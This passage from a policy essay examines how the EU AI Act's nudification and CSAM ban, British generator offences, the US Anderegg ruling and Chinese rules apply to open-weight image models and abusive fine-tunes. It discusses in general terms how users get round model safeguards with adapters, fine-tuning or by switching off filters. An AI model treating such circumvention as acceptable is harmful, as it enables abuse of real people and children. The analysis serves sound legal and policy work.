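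Civitai's ban could have shown how many users a model loses when a site removes it, but Kamachee and colleagues give no download figures from before and after. The re-uploads show only that the files survived. Visitors to Civitai could browse these models alongside sample pictures, and some of them may never have looked for the copies. Hugging Face could produce better evidence by requiring filters on a random half of its image-editing Spaces and recording how many people who were refused tried again on a Space in the other half.

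## The European Union's ban and Britain's criminal offences

Hosting sites have mostly written their own rules on fine-tunes, but legislators are now setting rules too. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM. The ban applies mainly to suppliers and can cover a general-purpose image generator with poor safeguards. Britain has made it a crime to make or supply abusive tools, which applies more directly to fine-tunes. Neither approach requires developers to build restrictions that hold in every copy.

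### The Grok scandal

Apps that digitally undress people had caused scandals in Europe for years. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, at times thousands in an hour.

Grok's developer ran the image editor on its own servers and still failed to prevent the abuse, so the scandal is weak evidence against open weights in particular. It more strongly suggests that legislators cannot count on companies to use the controls they have.

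In February 2026, 61 authorities from around the world issued a joint statement, coordinated by a working group of the Global Privacy Assembly. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that they were especially worried about generators built into widely used social media platforms. Members of the European Parliament had pushed for a ban, which became part of Regulation 2026/1744, a package otherwise meant to simplify the AI Act. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57.

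### What the ban covers

The European Union added two points to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as a 2011 directive defines it. Both prohibit placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that makes such material.

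A new paragraph, 1a, narrows the ban considerably. A provider, meaning the person or company that supplies the system, breaks it only in one of two situations:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct misuse.

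A deployer (someone who uses the system) breaks the ban only by using it in order to make the material, so getting such a picture by accident is not a breach.

The ban on intimate imagery also does not cover cartoons, pictures of people whom nobody could identify, or realistic pictures of someone partly undressed whose intimate parts do not show. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis. A system that produced only pictures like these would fall outside point (ba), however humiliating they were for the women. Edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background, are outside the ban too if they neither make the picture more revealing nor change the sexual activity it shows.

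A company may still offer a system intended for making nude pictures of real people if those people consent. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, says such a system should have appropriate means of reliably collecting and demonstrating consent. An online service could check a customer's identity and keep a record. A file of weights cannot do either, so it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully publish a downloadable model intended for this purpose without some separate consent check.

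The ban on systems that make CSAM applies regardless of consent. It applies directly in all 27 member states, as INHOPE explains, and covers synthetic material. It may therefore apply to a generator even in a country whose criminal law does not cover every picture the generator makes. The ban has narrow exceptions, including for police and some testers.

### The fines

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. A small business with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000, even if its entire business were undressing people in photographs.

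The rule protects small firms from ruinous fines for honest mistakes, but it also makes the ban a weaker deterrent for small sites whose whole business is illegal. An order to leave the market probably matters more to those sites than the fine. A large company with a general image generator has far more to lose, even though abuse may be a tiny part of its customers' activity.

### When a safeguard is adequate

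Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", so developers have to look to recital 12. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create an obligation by itself. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Developers have to allow for misuse that they know about or could reasonably foresee, including attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification".

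Those last four words matter a great deal for open weights. Rewording a prompt does not modify the model, while collecting hundreds of pictures and training the model on them for hours probably is a significant modification. But many users do something in between, such as changing a line of code to switch off an external filter or loading an adapter that a stranger has already trained.

The regulation does not specify whether "significant" refers to the user's effort or to the effect on the model. An adapter can greatly change the images a model produces, yet a user can download and load one in minutes. If the user's effort counts, a model could become non-compliant on the day someone else publishes an adapter for it. If the effect counts, the developer would be responsible for little more than the model as released.

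The second reading gives developers more certainty, but it would also let them ignore adapters they know thousands of people are using, unless the separate duty to correct misuse applies. A court could avoid both extremes by asking what the developer could have foreseen at release. Adapters that make a popular image model produce explicit images are foreseeable. But the text excludes any outcome that requires significant modification, even if that modification is foreseeable.

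Recital 12 gives eight examples of safeguards. Only two, cleaning the training data and refusal training, change the weights. The others include filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, and ways of detecting and reporting abuse. A company that runs its own service can use all eight, but one that publishes weights cannot make a private user keep a filter in place or follow a licence. The safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, so the regulation does not require every developer to use all eight.

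The state-of-the-art standard is also less demanding for open weights than it sounds. No published method reliably stops an image model from relearning a concept, so a developer can hardly breach the ban by failing to prevent it. At present, the standard for an open image model is probably to filter sexual content out of the training data, train the finished model to avoid prohibited pictures and test it before release. The standard could rise if an immunization method such as GIFT proved effective on current models.

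"State of the art" refers more naturally to the best measures that are available and reasonable for the system than to whatever most companies do. It should not have the second meaning, because the developers of open video models have reported few safeguards and would then set a low standard for themselves.

### Correcting misuse after an open release

The regulation treats correction separately from prevention, requiring the provider to take reasonable corrective measures when people get around the safeguards. Under Recital 12, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. Providers that keep effective control, for instance by offering the system through a web page, could also track and report misuse.

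This allowance is sensible because nobody can recall a published file. A developer could still be expected to replace the version it distributes and ask hosting sites to remove abusive fine-tunes.

The recital does not make the same explicit allowance for prevention, and it leaves room for two opposing arguments. One is that an open-weight developer should take more care before release because it can do so little afterwards. The other is that preventive measures must also be reasonable for the specific system, and some that work well on a company's servers are useless in a downloadable file.

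### Models and systems

Article 5's bans apply to AI systems, but a developer of open weights publishes a model. Under the original AI Act of 2024, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, an image generator's weights cannot produce an image until a program loads and runs them.

An online image editor is clearly a system, and a bare file of weights probably is not. Many releases are harder to classify because they include a script that runs the model or a page where people can try it. The list of things that can make an output foreseeable also complicates classification, because it includes a system's training and architecture, which mostly belong to the model inside it.

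In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to systems that Article 5 prohibits. But he also says it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as supplying a finished system.

### The developer of the base model

Suppose a company publishes an image model with a program that runs it, and a court treats the two as a system. A general image generator is not intended to produce CSAM, so the case would depend on whether such output was foreseeable and reproducible, and on the company's safeguards.

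Black Forest Labs would have a fairly good defence for FLUX.2, because it combined data filtering and later training with outside tests before release. Alibaba's one sentence about filtering in its report on the video generator Wan would be weak evidence by itself. A new release with the safeguards of the first Stable Diffusion would have the weakest defence.

"Reproducible" could also cause disputes. The word presumably excludes an output that nobody can repeat. But someone running a downloaded model can keep trying until even a rare output recurs, so a court might reasonably expect a lower failure rate from a downloadable model than from an online service. The regulation sets no rate for either.

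The ban's effect on old models is also uncertain. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, which happened in 2022 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Koever notes that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. A company can adapt an online service, but not copies of a model on other people's computers.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the proposed ban but wanted legislators to ensure it would not catch legitimate uses. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, also opposed making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, warning that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The ban's exclusion of outcomes that require significant modification largely meets this concern. It also means that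 the ban requires much less than the tamper resistance researchers have been trying to build.

### The person who publishes an abusive fine-tune

Under Koever's reading of the new rules, a deliberately modified open model is a new system, and the person who modified it is responsible for it. The original developer would not be responsible if someone removed the safeguards. Alexandersson applies the same reasoning to adapters. In his view, anyone who makes an adapter for digitally undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system and breaks the law by sharing it on a site available in the EU.

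This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but Article 5 does not mention fine-tunes or adapters. A fine-tune packaged as an app is an easy case. An adapter is harder because it works only with a base model and a program to run them both. To apply Article 5 to an adapter, a court would have to treat it as a system itself, or decide that its maker is supplying a system whose other parts come from someone else.

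The uploader's motives could matter too. The AI Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free. A person who uploads adapters to attract paying customers is probably covered. A hobbyist who shares one for free could argue that there was no commercial activity. Exempting the hobbyist would be odd, since a free adapter can do as much harm as one that earns money.

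The uploader's own description will often be the best evidence of an adapter's purpose. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its instructions and promotional material, so an adapter named as a tool for undressing women leaves little doubt. The purpose is much less clear if a user combines an adapter for an actress's face with someone else's adapter for nudity. Each uploader could truthfully say that their file alone did not produce the prohibited picture.

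### Hosting sites

A site that only stores someone else's model does not obviously place it on the market, put it into service or use it, which are the three acts that Article 5 prohibits. Its main obligations come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A site can become liable under that law if it knows about illegal material and does not act quickly. Alexandersson expects this to affect sites that distribute open models, but says it is not yet clear how many files they will remove. If courts decide that an abusive adapter is not a system, Article 5 will give a site no reason to delete it, though the site's own rules or another law may.

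A site that runs the models can less easily deny that a system is involved, and each online image editor that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face was plainly a system. However, one person may have chosen the model and built the page while Hugging Face supplied the computing power, and the regulation does not specify how to divide responsibility between them.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules extended. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50, 46 women and four men, to deepfake pornography. That figure includes traces left in search results. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, web pages placed their biographies or portraits beside links to nudifying tools.

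They want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They would also require hosts, app stores and payment companies to check whom they do business with. Their strongest argument is that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms. A duty on the companies that supply those sites might have more effect than another rule for the sites themselves. The EU also has no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours.

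### People who run a model at home

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the 2024 Act defines that word to exclude people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition. The ban therefore does not seem to cover private users, although Stanciuc reports that it covers anyone who uses an app to make prohibited pictures, and Alexandersson says that digitally undressing an identifiable person on a home computer breaches Article 5 directly.

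A business that makes such pictures for customers is therefore a deployer, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate on his own computer probably is not. The teenager may still have broken his country's criminal law, and Alexandersson expects national law to deal with most private users. He suggests that the possible charges in Sweden include unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography offences.

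Recital 15 confirms that the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution. If a country also imposes penalties of a criminal nature for breaches of the AI Act, it has to respect the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence.

### Is the standard too vague?

Developers can object that Article 5 exposes them to enormous fines for failing to meet a standard it does not define. It sets no acceptable failure rate and lists no tests that would satisfy a regulator. A company that risks 7% of its turnover by blocking too little, but only a few annoyed customers by blocking too much, will probably refuse lawful pictures to be safe. Alexandersson predicts this, and adds that a future law could use the same controls to restrict other content.

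One reply is that any fixed standard would soon be out of date. A limit on failure rates that seemed strict for one year's models could be easy to meet a year later, and developers would have no legal reason to do better. A company could also install every measure on a fixed list and ignore whether they worked. Recital 12 avoids these problems by basing the standard on what the safeguards achieve.

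The flexible wording also protects developers. Recital 14 defends the ban as a limited interference with free expression and business, partly because providers of general systems only have to take reasonable and adequate measures. They do not have to guarantee that nobody will produce a prohibited picture. A stricter definition might have been clearer, but it might also have been impossible for any open-weight model to meet.

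This reply works better for a large company than for a university laboratory. The company can commission an evaluation, keep the results and change the model if a regulator objects. A small group may not be able to afford this and may decide not to publish a useful model, even though a court would have accepted its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's concern about the market therefore remains relevant.

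The European Commission may settle some of these questions. On 2 December it published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The most useful additions for open-weight developers would be a clear answer on whether weights released with a basic program form a system, and examples of modifications that count as significant. The final guidelines will influence regulators, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

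### The first days of enforcement

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office both enforce the ban. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, according to a report that Koever cites. The AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for those embedded in very large online platforms, which would include Grok on X. If a business builds a nudifying app on someone else's open model, a national authority would normally handle the case. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

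The researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular nudifying websites as the ban took effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says nine were still available from at least two EU countries. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to say they have consent.

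A tick box falls far short of the reliable collection of consent that recital 12 describes. The test came too early to show whether enforcement will work. But these sites should be the easiest cases, because nobody needs to argue about foreseeable misuse when a site advertises the prohibited service. Authorities that struggle with them are unlikely to investigate the training data of an open image model soon.

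On the first day, the Commission also used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifying apps. The requests could cut off many casual users, who tend to find apps through a store or a search engine. They do little about adapters, because the four services don't include Civitai or Hugging Face.

### Britain's offences

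Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a CSAM generator. When the government announced the plan in February 2025, it proposed a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bill it introduced that month defined a generator as any thing, including a program or information in electronic form, made or adapted to create CSAM or help create it.

Britain's wording fits an adapter much better than the EU's does. An adapter is information in electronic form, so a prosecutor does not have to show that it forms a complete system. The word "adapted" describes fine-tuning almost exactly. It also does not matter whether the person shared the file as part of a business.

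The possession offence covers people whom the EU's ban leaves to national law. Someone who keeps an abusive adapter at home can be guilty even if the police find no pictures, for example because he deleted them or hasn't made any yet. Because prosecutors can charge him with possessing the generator, they may not need to argue that its weights count as an illegal picture.

An ordinary base model should fall outside the offence. Its developer made it to draw almost anything, so a person who downloads it does not possess a CSAM generator merely because it could be misused. The difficult cases again involve combinations. Someone who loads two individually harmless adapters together to make abusive pictures has arguably adapted the model for that purpose. If the police find the two files stored separately, it will be harder to prove what that person meant to do with them.

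Prosecutors also need to establish what a file is for. The file's name, its training images or the owner's messages may make this obvious. If not, investigators need technical evidence. Gaussian probing looks for signs that an adapter was trained on CSAM. It could help investigators choose which files to examine, but its false alarms make it unsuitable as the only proof of guilt.

Separate offences deal with tools for making intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published in October 2026, gives police guidance on sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Related British legislation from 2025 defines a purported intimate image as one that appears to show an adult in an intimate state but is not, or not entirely, a real photograph or film.

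The title of the guidance refers to making and supplying these generators, not to possessing them. It is reasonable to treat them differently from CSAM generators, because an adult can consent to a nude picture and so may have a lawful use for a tool that makes one. The guidance is non-statutory, so it advises the police but does not change the offences. The Home Office says it may also help other agencies and voluntary groups that work with victims.

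### A duty on developers or a crime attached to the file

An advantage of the EU's approach is that it targets relatively few companies. Regulators could realistically ask the developers of the ten popular families of open video models what they filtered, how they tested and how they handled reports of misuse. No police force could examine all the adapters that Civitai users train in a year, and many of those users are anonymous or live in other countries.

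A duty on developers can also prevent harm before anyone has committed a crime. If a base model cannot draw nudity when it is released, everyone who wants abusive pictures has to find or train an adapter. The British offence does not cover the base model's release, but it means that whoever makes the adapter risks prison.

But the EU's duty weakens at about the point where fine-tuning begins, because the developer does not have to prevent outcomes that require significant modification. The British CSAM offence is most useful from that point on, and it puts the blame on the person who chose to create an abusive tool instead of on a developer who may have taken every reasonable precaution. The two approaches therefore work better together.

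Someone who already makes CSAM risks prison for the pictures, so a further offence for the software may not deter him. It could matter more to someone who builds adapters for others but never makes a picture himself, because he may have assumed that only his customers were breaking the law. For intimate imagery of adults, an offence of supplying the tool could similarly deter app makers, who find it harder to stay hidden because they need customers and payment services.

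The EU is preparing a similar offence. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. According to INHOPE, the revised rules cover AI systems "specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM". This would make it a crime across the EU to create a fine-tune for that purpose, though the word "systems" could reopen the argument about adapters. The EU still has to adopt the directive formally, and each member state must then write it into national law.

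## The dispute over central rules in the United States and China

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, ruled that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of obscene AI-generated images of children if they depict no real child. Federal prosecutors in those states can therefore no longer charge a person merely for keeping such images at home. In Britain, a person can go to prison for keeping a CSAM generator at home, even if the police find no images.

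The ruling concerns users, but the Supreme Court decisions it relies on would also affect any challenge to a law that required developers to restrict their models. The United States has no such federal law. China bans far more sexual content, but its rules apply mainly to services offered to the public in China, not to weights that people download elsewhere.

### The Anderegg ruling

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg and allege that he made the images by running Stable Diffusion on his own laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a child under 16. The district court dismissed only the possession charge.

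The appeals court agreed. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, relied mainly on four Supreme Court decisions:

| Decision | Material | What the Supreme Court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films kept at home | A state may not punish private possession |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children, offered for sale | A state may ban them even if they are not obscene |
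| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Sexual images of real children, kept at home | A state may punish possession even at home |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Computer-generated images that involve no real child | Congress may not ban them without regard to whether they are obscene |

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with a narrower ban on obscene images, which applies even if the child depicted does not exist. Prosecutors used that law against Anderegg. They conceded that his images showed no real child, so the 1982 and 1990 decisions, which rest on harm to real children, did not directly apply.

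The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's offence involved interstate commerce, since his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Lee replied that the charge still punished him for what he kept at home. If downloading software were enough to remove the protection, hardly anyone with a computer would have it. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only images of adults, but that decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

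The government then gave several reasons for treating generated images like photographs of abuse. Offenders could use them to groom children, and looking at them could make abuse seem normal. Banning them could shrink the market for real abuse images. Prosecutors also find it increasingly hard to prove that a realistic picture shows a real child. Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002, and that a lower court had to follow that ruling despite "some misgivings".

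Of the Supreme Court's 2002 arguments, the one about the market has weakened the most. The Court thought that if generated images were a perfect substitute, they would drive out real ones, because few producers would risk prison by abusing children. But offenders now train models on photographs of abuse victims, so demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones. Lee raised this possibility in a separate opinion, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined, and noted that it would implicate many of the concerns in *Osborne*. The record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to settle the question.

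The argument about proof has also become stronger. In 2002, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prosecute unlawful ones. Lee's separate opinion cites experts who think technology may have made such prosecutions impossible.

The evidence that looking at such images leads to abuse is less clear. The judges cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9% of people convicted of possession had also engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. That figure cannot show whether the images caused the conduct. In an earlier report, the Commission concluded that, according to most research at the time, viewing such material does not cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences.

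### What remains a crime

Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The production charge matters most for private use of image models, since anyone who generates a picture also produces it. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether that charge is constitutional, because the government appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge. Future defendants will probably argue that a right to keep a picture at home means little if making it there is a crime. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments about buying or importing obscene material, but has not decided this one.

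The ruling does not protect images of real children. The Supreme Court has never fully settled the status of innocent photographs altered to look sexual, but in 2002 it said they affect real children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that most federal prosecutions over AI-generated CSAM have involved altered images of real children. Anderegg's case is therefore unusual, and the ruling may affect relatively few prosecutions.

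Courts outside the Seventh Circuit do not have to follow its ruling. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the ruling as a possible constitutional test for Texas law, which also bans possession of obscene images that appear to show a child.

The government normally had 90 days, until 23 November, to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, although a justice can extend this by up to 60 days. No petition appears to have become public by early December. The child-protection group PACT, in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, urges the Court to revisit its "dial-up-era jurisprudence". Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the 2002 reasoning at least deserves reconsideration. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity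 Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography.

In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), to review a conviction under the same statute for a hand-drawn cartoon. A new decision could therefore affect much more than realistic AI images. Generated children are hard to tell from real ones, which is a good argument for banning photorealistic images but does not justify banning a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph.

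### Publishing and removing intimate images

The main federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. It makes "knowingly publishing" such images a crime, whether they are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*), so someone who makes a fake nude picture but shows it to nobody does not commit the offence.

Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to give people a way to request removal. A platform has 48 hours after a valid request to delete the image and any identical copies it knows about, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty (FTC (2026)). The duty covers sites that mainly provide a forum for users' content and those that regularly host nonconsensual intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take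 It Down Act*. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

A site such as Civitai, where users post pictures and models, could well qualify as a platform, but the duty covers only photos and videos, not LoRA adapters. A woman whose face someone used to train an adapter could have the sample pictures removed within two days while the adapter stayed available. To get the adapter removed, she would have to rely on the site's own rules or another law.

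The FTC has already used the Act against suppliers of nudifying tools, sending warning letters to 12 companies because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters put useful pressure on these companies, but a company could comply by adding a working request form and keep selling the tool.

### State laws on tools

Some US states regulate the tools themselves. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. In 2025, Tennessee made it a crime to produce, distribute or possess software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. A California law lets victims sue businesses, potentially including hosting companies, that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate.

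The Texas law fits a nudifying app, and prosecutors could try to apply Tennessee's to an adapter trained on abuse images. Neither law fits a general image generator, because its developer has many other purposes. A "sole intent" requirement is especially easy for a supplier to avoid, since an app that also removes photo backgrounds has a second purpose. A court might reject that argument, but the wording lets a supplier make it.

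### Doe's suit against xAI

Victims can also pressure developers by suing them. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, describes a suit that a woman using the name Jane Doe filed in August 2026 against xAI, the developer of Grok. Someone abused her when she was a small child and distributed recordings of the abuse. She alleges that this material got into Grok and that the chatbot has produced new abuse images of her. According to the complaint, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified such images. Doe's lawyers also argue that xAI treats public posts on X and Grok's own pictures as training data by default, so new abuse images could be used to train later versions.

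These are allegations, and a picture that resembles Doe does not by itself prove that xAI trained on recordings of her, because someone could have uploaded her photograph and asked Grok to alter it. Clean training data would not prevent that kind of alteration. The company would have to block the request.

A victory for Doe could make all developers more careful about their data, including those that publish weights. But unlike those developers, xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could change the model or add a filter for every user at once. A court could order an open-weight developer to pay damages or stop distributing a model, but it could not make the developer retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

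### Federal policy on open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for developing or deploying open-weight models. President Biden's 2023 executive order had introduced safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The standards agency NIST offered a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

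The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases and left the decision to publish with the developer. Congress has not since passed a law requiring open-weight developers to filter sexual content, test for CSAM or make a model resist fine-tuning. Ordinary criminal law still applies, so a developer may not knowingly keep CSAM in a training set. But publishing a general image generator with weak safeguards is not in itself a federal crime.

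### China's rules on generated content

Kamachee and colleagues found that four families of open video models accounted for most explicit results. Chinese companies make two of these families, Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. China has stricter rules than the United States on what AI may generate. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, prohibit obscene and pornographic content regardless of whether the person shown is real, adult or consenting.

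Özcan and colleagues report that the Measures apply to both open and closed models, but deal with conventional matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Their effect on published weights depends on who offers a service. The Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A company that puts Wan into a Chinese app therefore has to prevent prohibited content. If the company finds such content, it has to stop the model from generating it, take corrective steps such as retraining, and report it to the authorities.

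Those duties apply to the service and do little about downloaded copies. The definition of a provider mentions programming interfaces, which let other companies use a model online, but not downloadable weights. A regulator might still treat a release as a service, especially if the developer also runs the model on a website. Even then, fixing the Chinese service would not change copies already downloaded in the United States.

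China has also required AI services to label generated content since September 2025. These labels could help police and platforms recognise fakes, but Tse and colleagues point out that a user can run an open model without adding labels, or remove labelling built into the weights.

The popularity of Wan for explicit videos suggests that a country's strict rules do not ensure strong restrictions on its models when people use them abroad. China bans pornography entirely, but however well Alibaba filtered Wan's data, people in other countries have made thousands of explicit videos with the model.

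Chinese authorities have shown some interest in open models specifically. The standards committee TC260 advises developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Even if every developer followed this advice, users could still ignore the prohibitions.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

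The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 is more detailed, but it is voluntary and covers only general-purpose models near the frontier. Its main risk categories include cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. It does not address CSAM or other sexual content, and deepfakes appear only in a passage about labelling.

The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. To place a model, the developer considers what a skilled person could make it do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could cope with the harm. The first consideration is a good starting point for image models too, because it includes foreseeable fine-tunes in the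 risk.

However, the framework could lead to opposite results if applied literally to image generators. It recommends lighter measures, such as simplified testing and self-regulation, for models well below the frontier. An image generator small enough for a home computer might qualify for these measures even though its size makes it easier to misuse. But a green-zone release also requires acceptable risk from modified versions, including those with their safeguards removed. If a regulator considered the ability to produce CSAM an unacceptable risk, hardly any current open image model could pass, since none is known to resist determined fine-tuning.

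The proposal for staged release would be easier to adapt. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its language model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A video developer could do the same, but none of the ten developers Kamachee and colleagues studied reported a staged release.

### Binding duties on developers

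Jankowicz, who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, wants regulation to keep abuse images out of training data and require strong guardrails. PACT also wants the law to protect children from the generation of new CSAM. The developers of ten popular families of open video models reported few voluntary safeguards, which supports the case for regulation.

Jankowicz goes too far when she argues that actual children were "necessarily" used to make AI-generated CSAM because models learn from abuse images. That is a serious concern for Stable Diffusion's early versions, whose training data contained such images. But a model can produce CSAM without having trained on any, so a generated picture does not prove that the developer trained on abuse images.

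A duty to check training data for known abuse images would be easy to justify, because no legitimate model needs them. Requiring developers to report what they filtered and how they tested a model would also burden few users. But a duty to ensure that no fine-tune can ever produce CSAM would in practice ban open image models, or at least those that can draw people, because no published method achieves this.

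### The fear of concentrated power

Supporters of open models have good reasons to resist such a ban. Tse and colleagues say the benefits of open weights include more competition, better access for developing countries, and a greater say for people outside the leading AI companies. A rule that only a few large companies could satisfy would undermine all of these.

Even a moderate duty could favour large companies, because checking millions of pictures costs a small developer about as much as a large one. An exemption for small developers or small models would help, but it would also cover many of the generators that are easiest to fine-tune at home.

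Regulators could reduce this conflict by sharing the costs. A public body could provide lists of known abuse images and a testing service, so that university laboratories need not build their own. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to banning releases or requiring expensive licences, but a much weaker one to a duty that comes with free tools. It also doesn't justify how little a large company such as Alibaba reveals about its filtering.

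### The fear of wider censorship

Free-speech advocates worry more about what a government would restrict next. Coleman (2026), in *AI & the First Amendment*, told Kentucky legislators that the Constitution protects AI developers as well as users. On that view, a law about what a model may generate can violate a developer's rights even if it punishes no user.

Researchers have used the same erasure technique to remove nudity and artists' styles, and a government could ask for the removal of a politician's face. In China, the provision that bans pornography also bans content that incites subversion or harms the national image. A service that has built a system to block pornography can use it to block the other banned content too.

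Pressure to restrict more sexual content exists in the United States too. *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (Candeub, 2026) argues for stronger regulation of obscenity after the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Candeub is general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, so this is more than a fringe opinion, though it is still some way from a rule about AI models.

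American courts provide some protection against a wider ban. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that the government may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". A law that made developers remove all nudity to prevent CSAM would be open to this objection. A duty to remove known abuse images would be much harder to object to, because developers generally cannot lawfully possess those images anyway.

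Because current restrictions are weak, they are also less useful for censorship. If a few hours of further training can restore a model's ability to generate nudity, it can probably restore its ability to generate a politician's face. Censorship is a greater danger on online services, where users cannot change the model, and on hosting sites, which can delete a fine-tune for all their users. Better tamper resistance would make censorship a more reasonable fear for open weights too. Any method that kept CSAM out of every fine-tune would deserve close scrutiny before a government could choose what else to block with it.

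### Moving to another country's models

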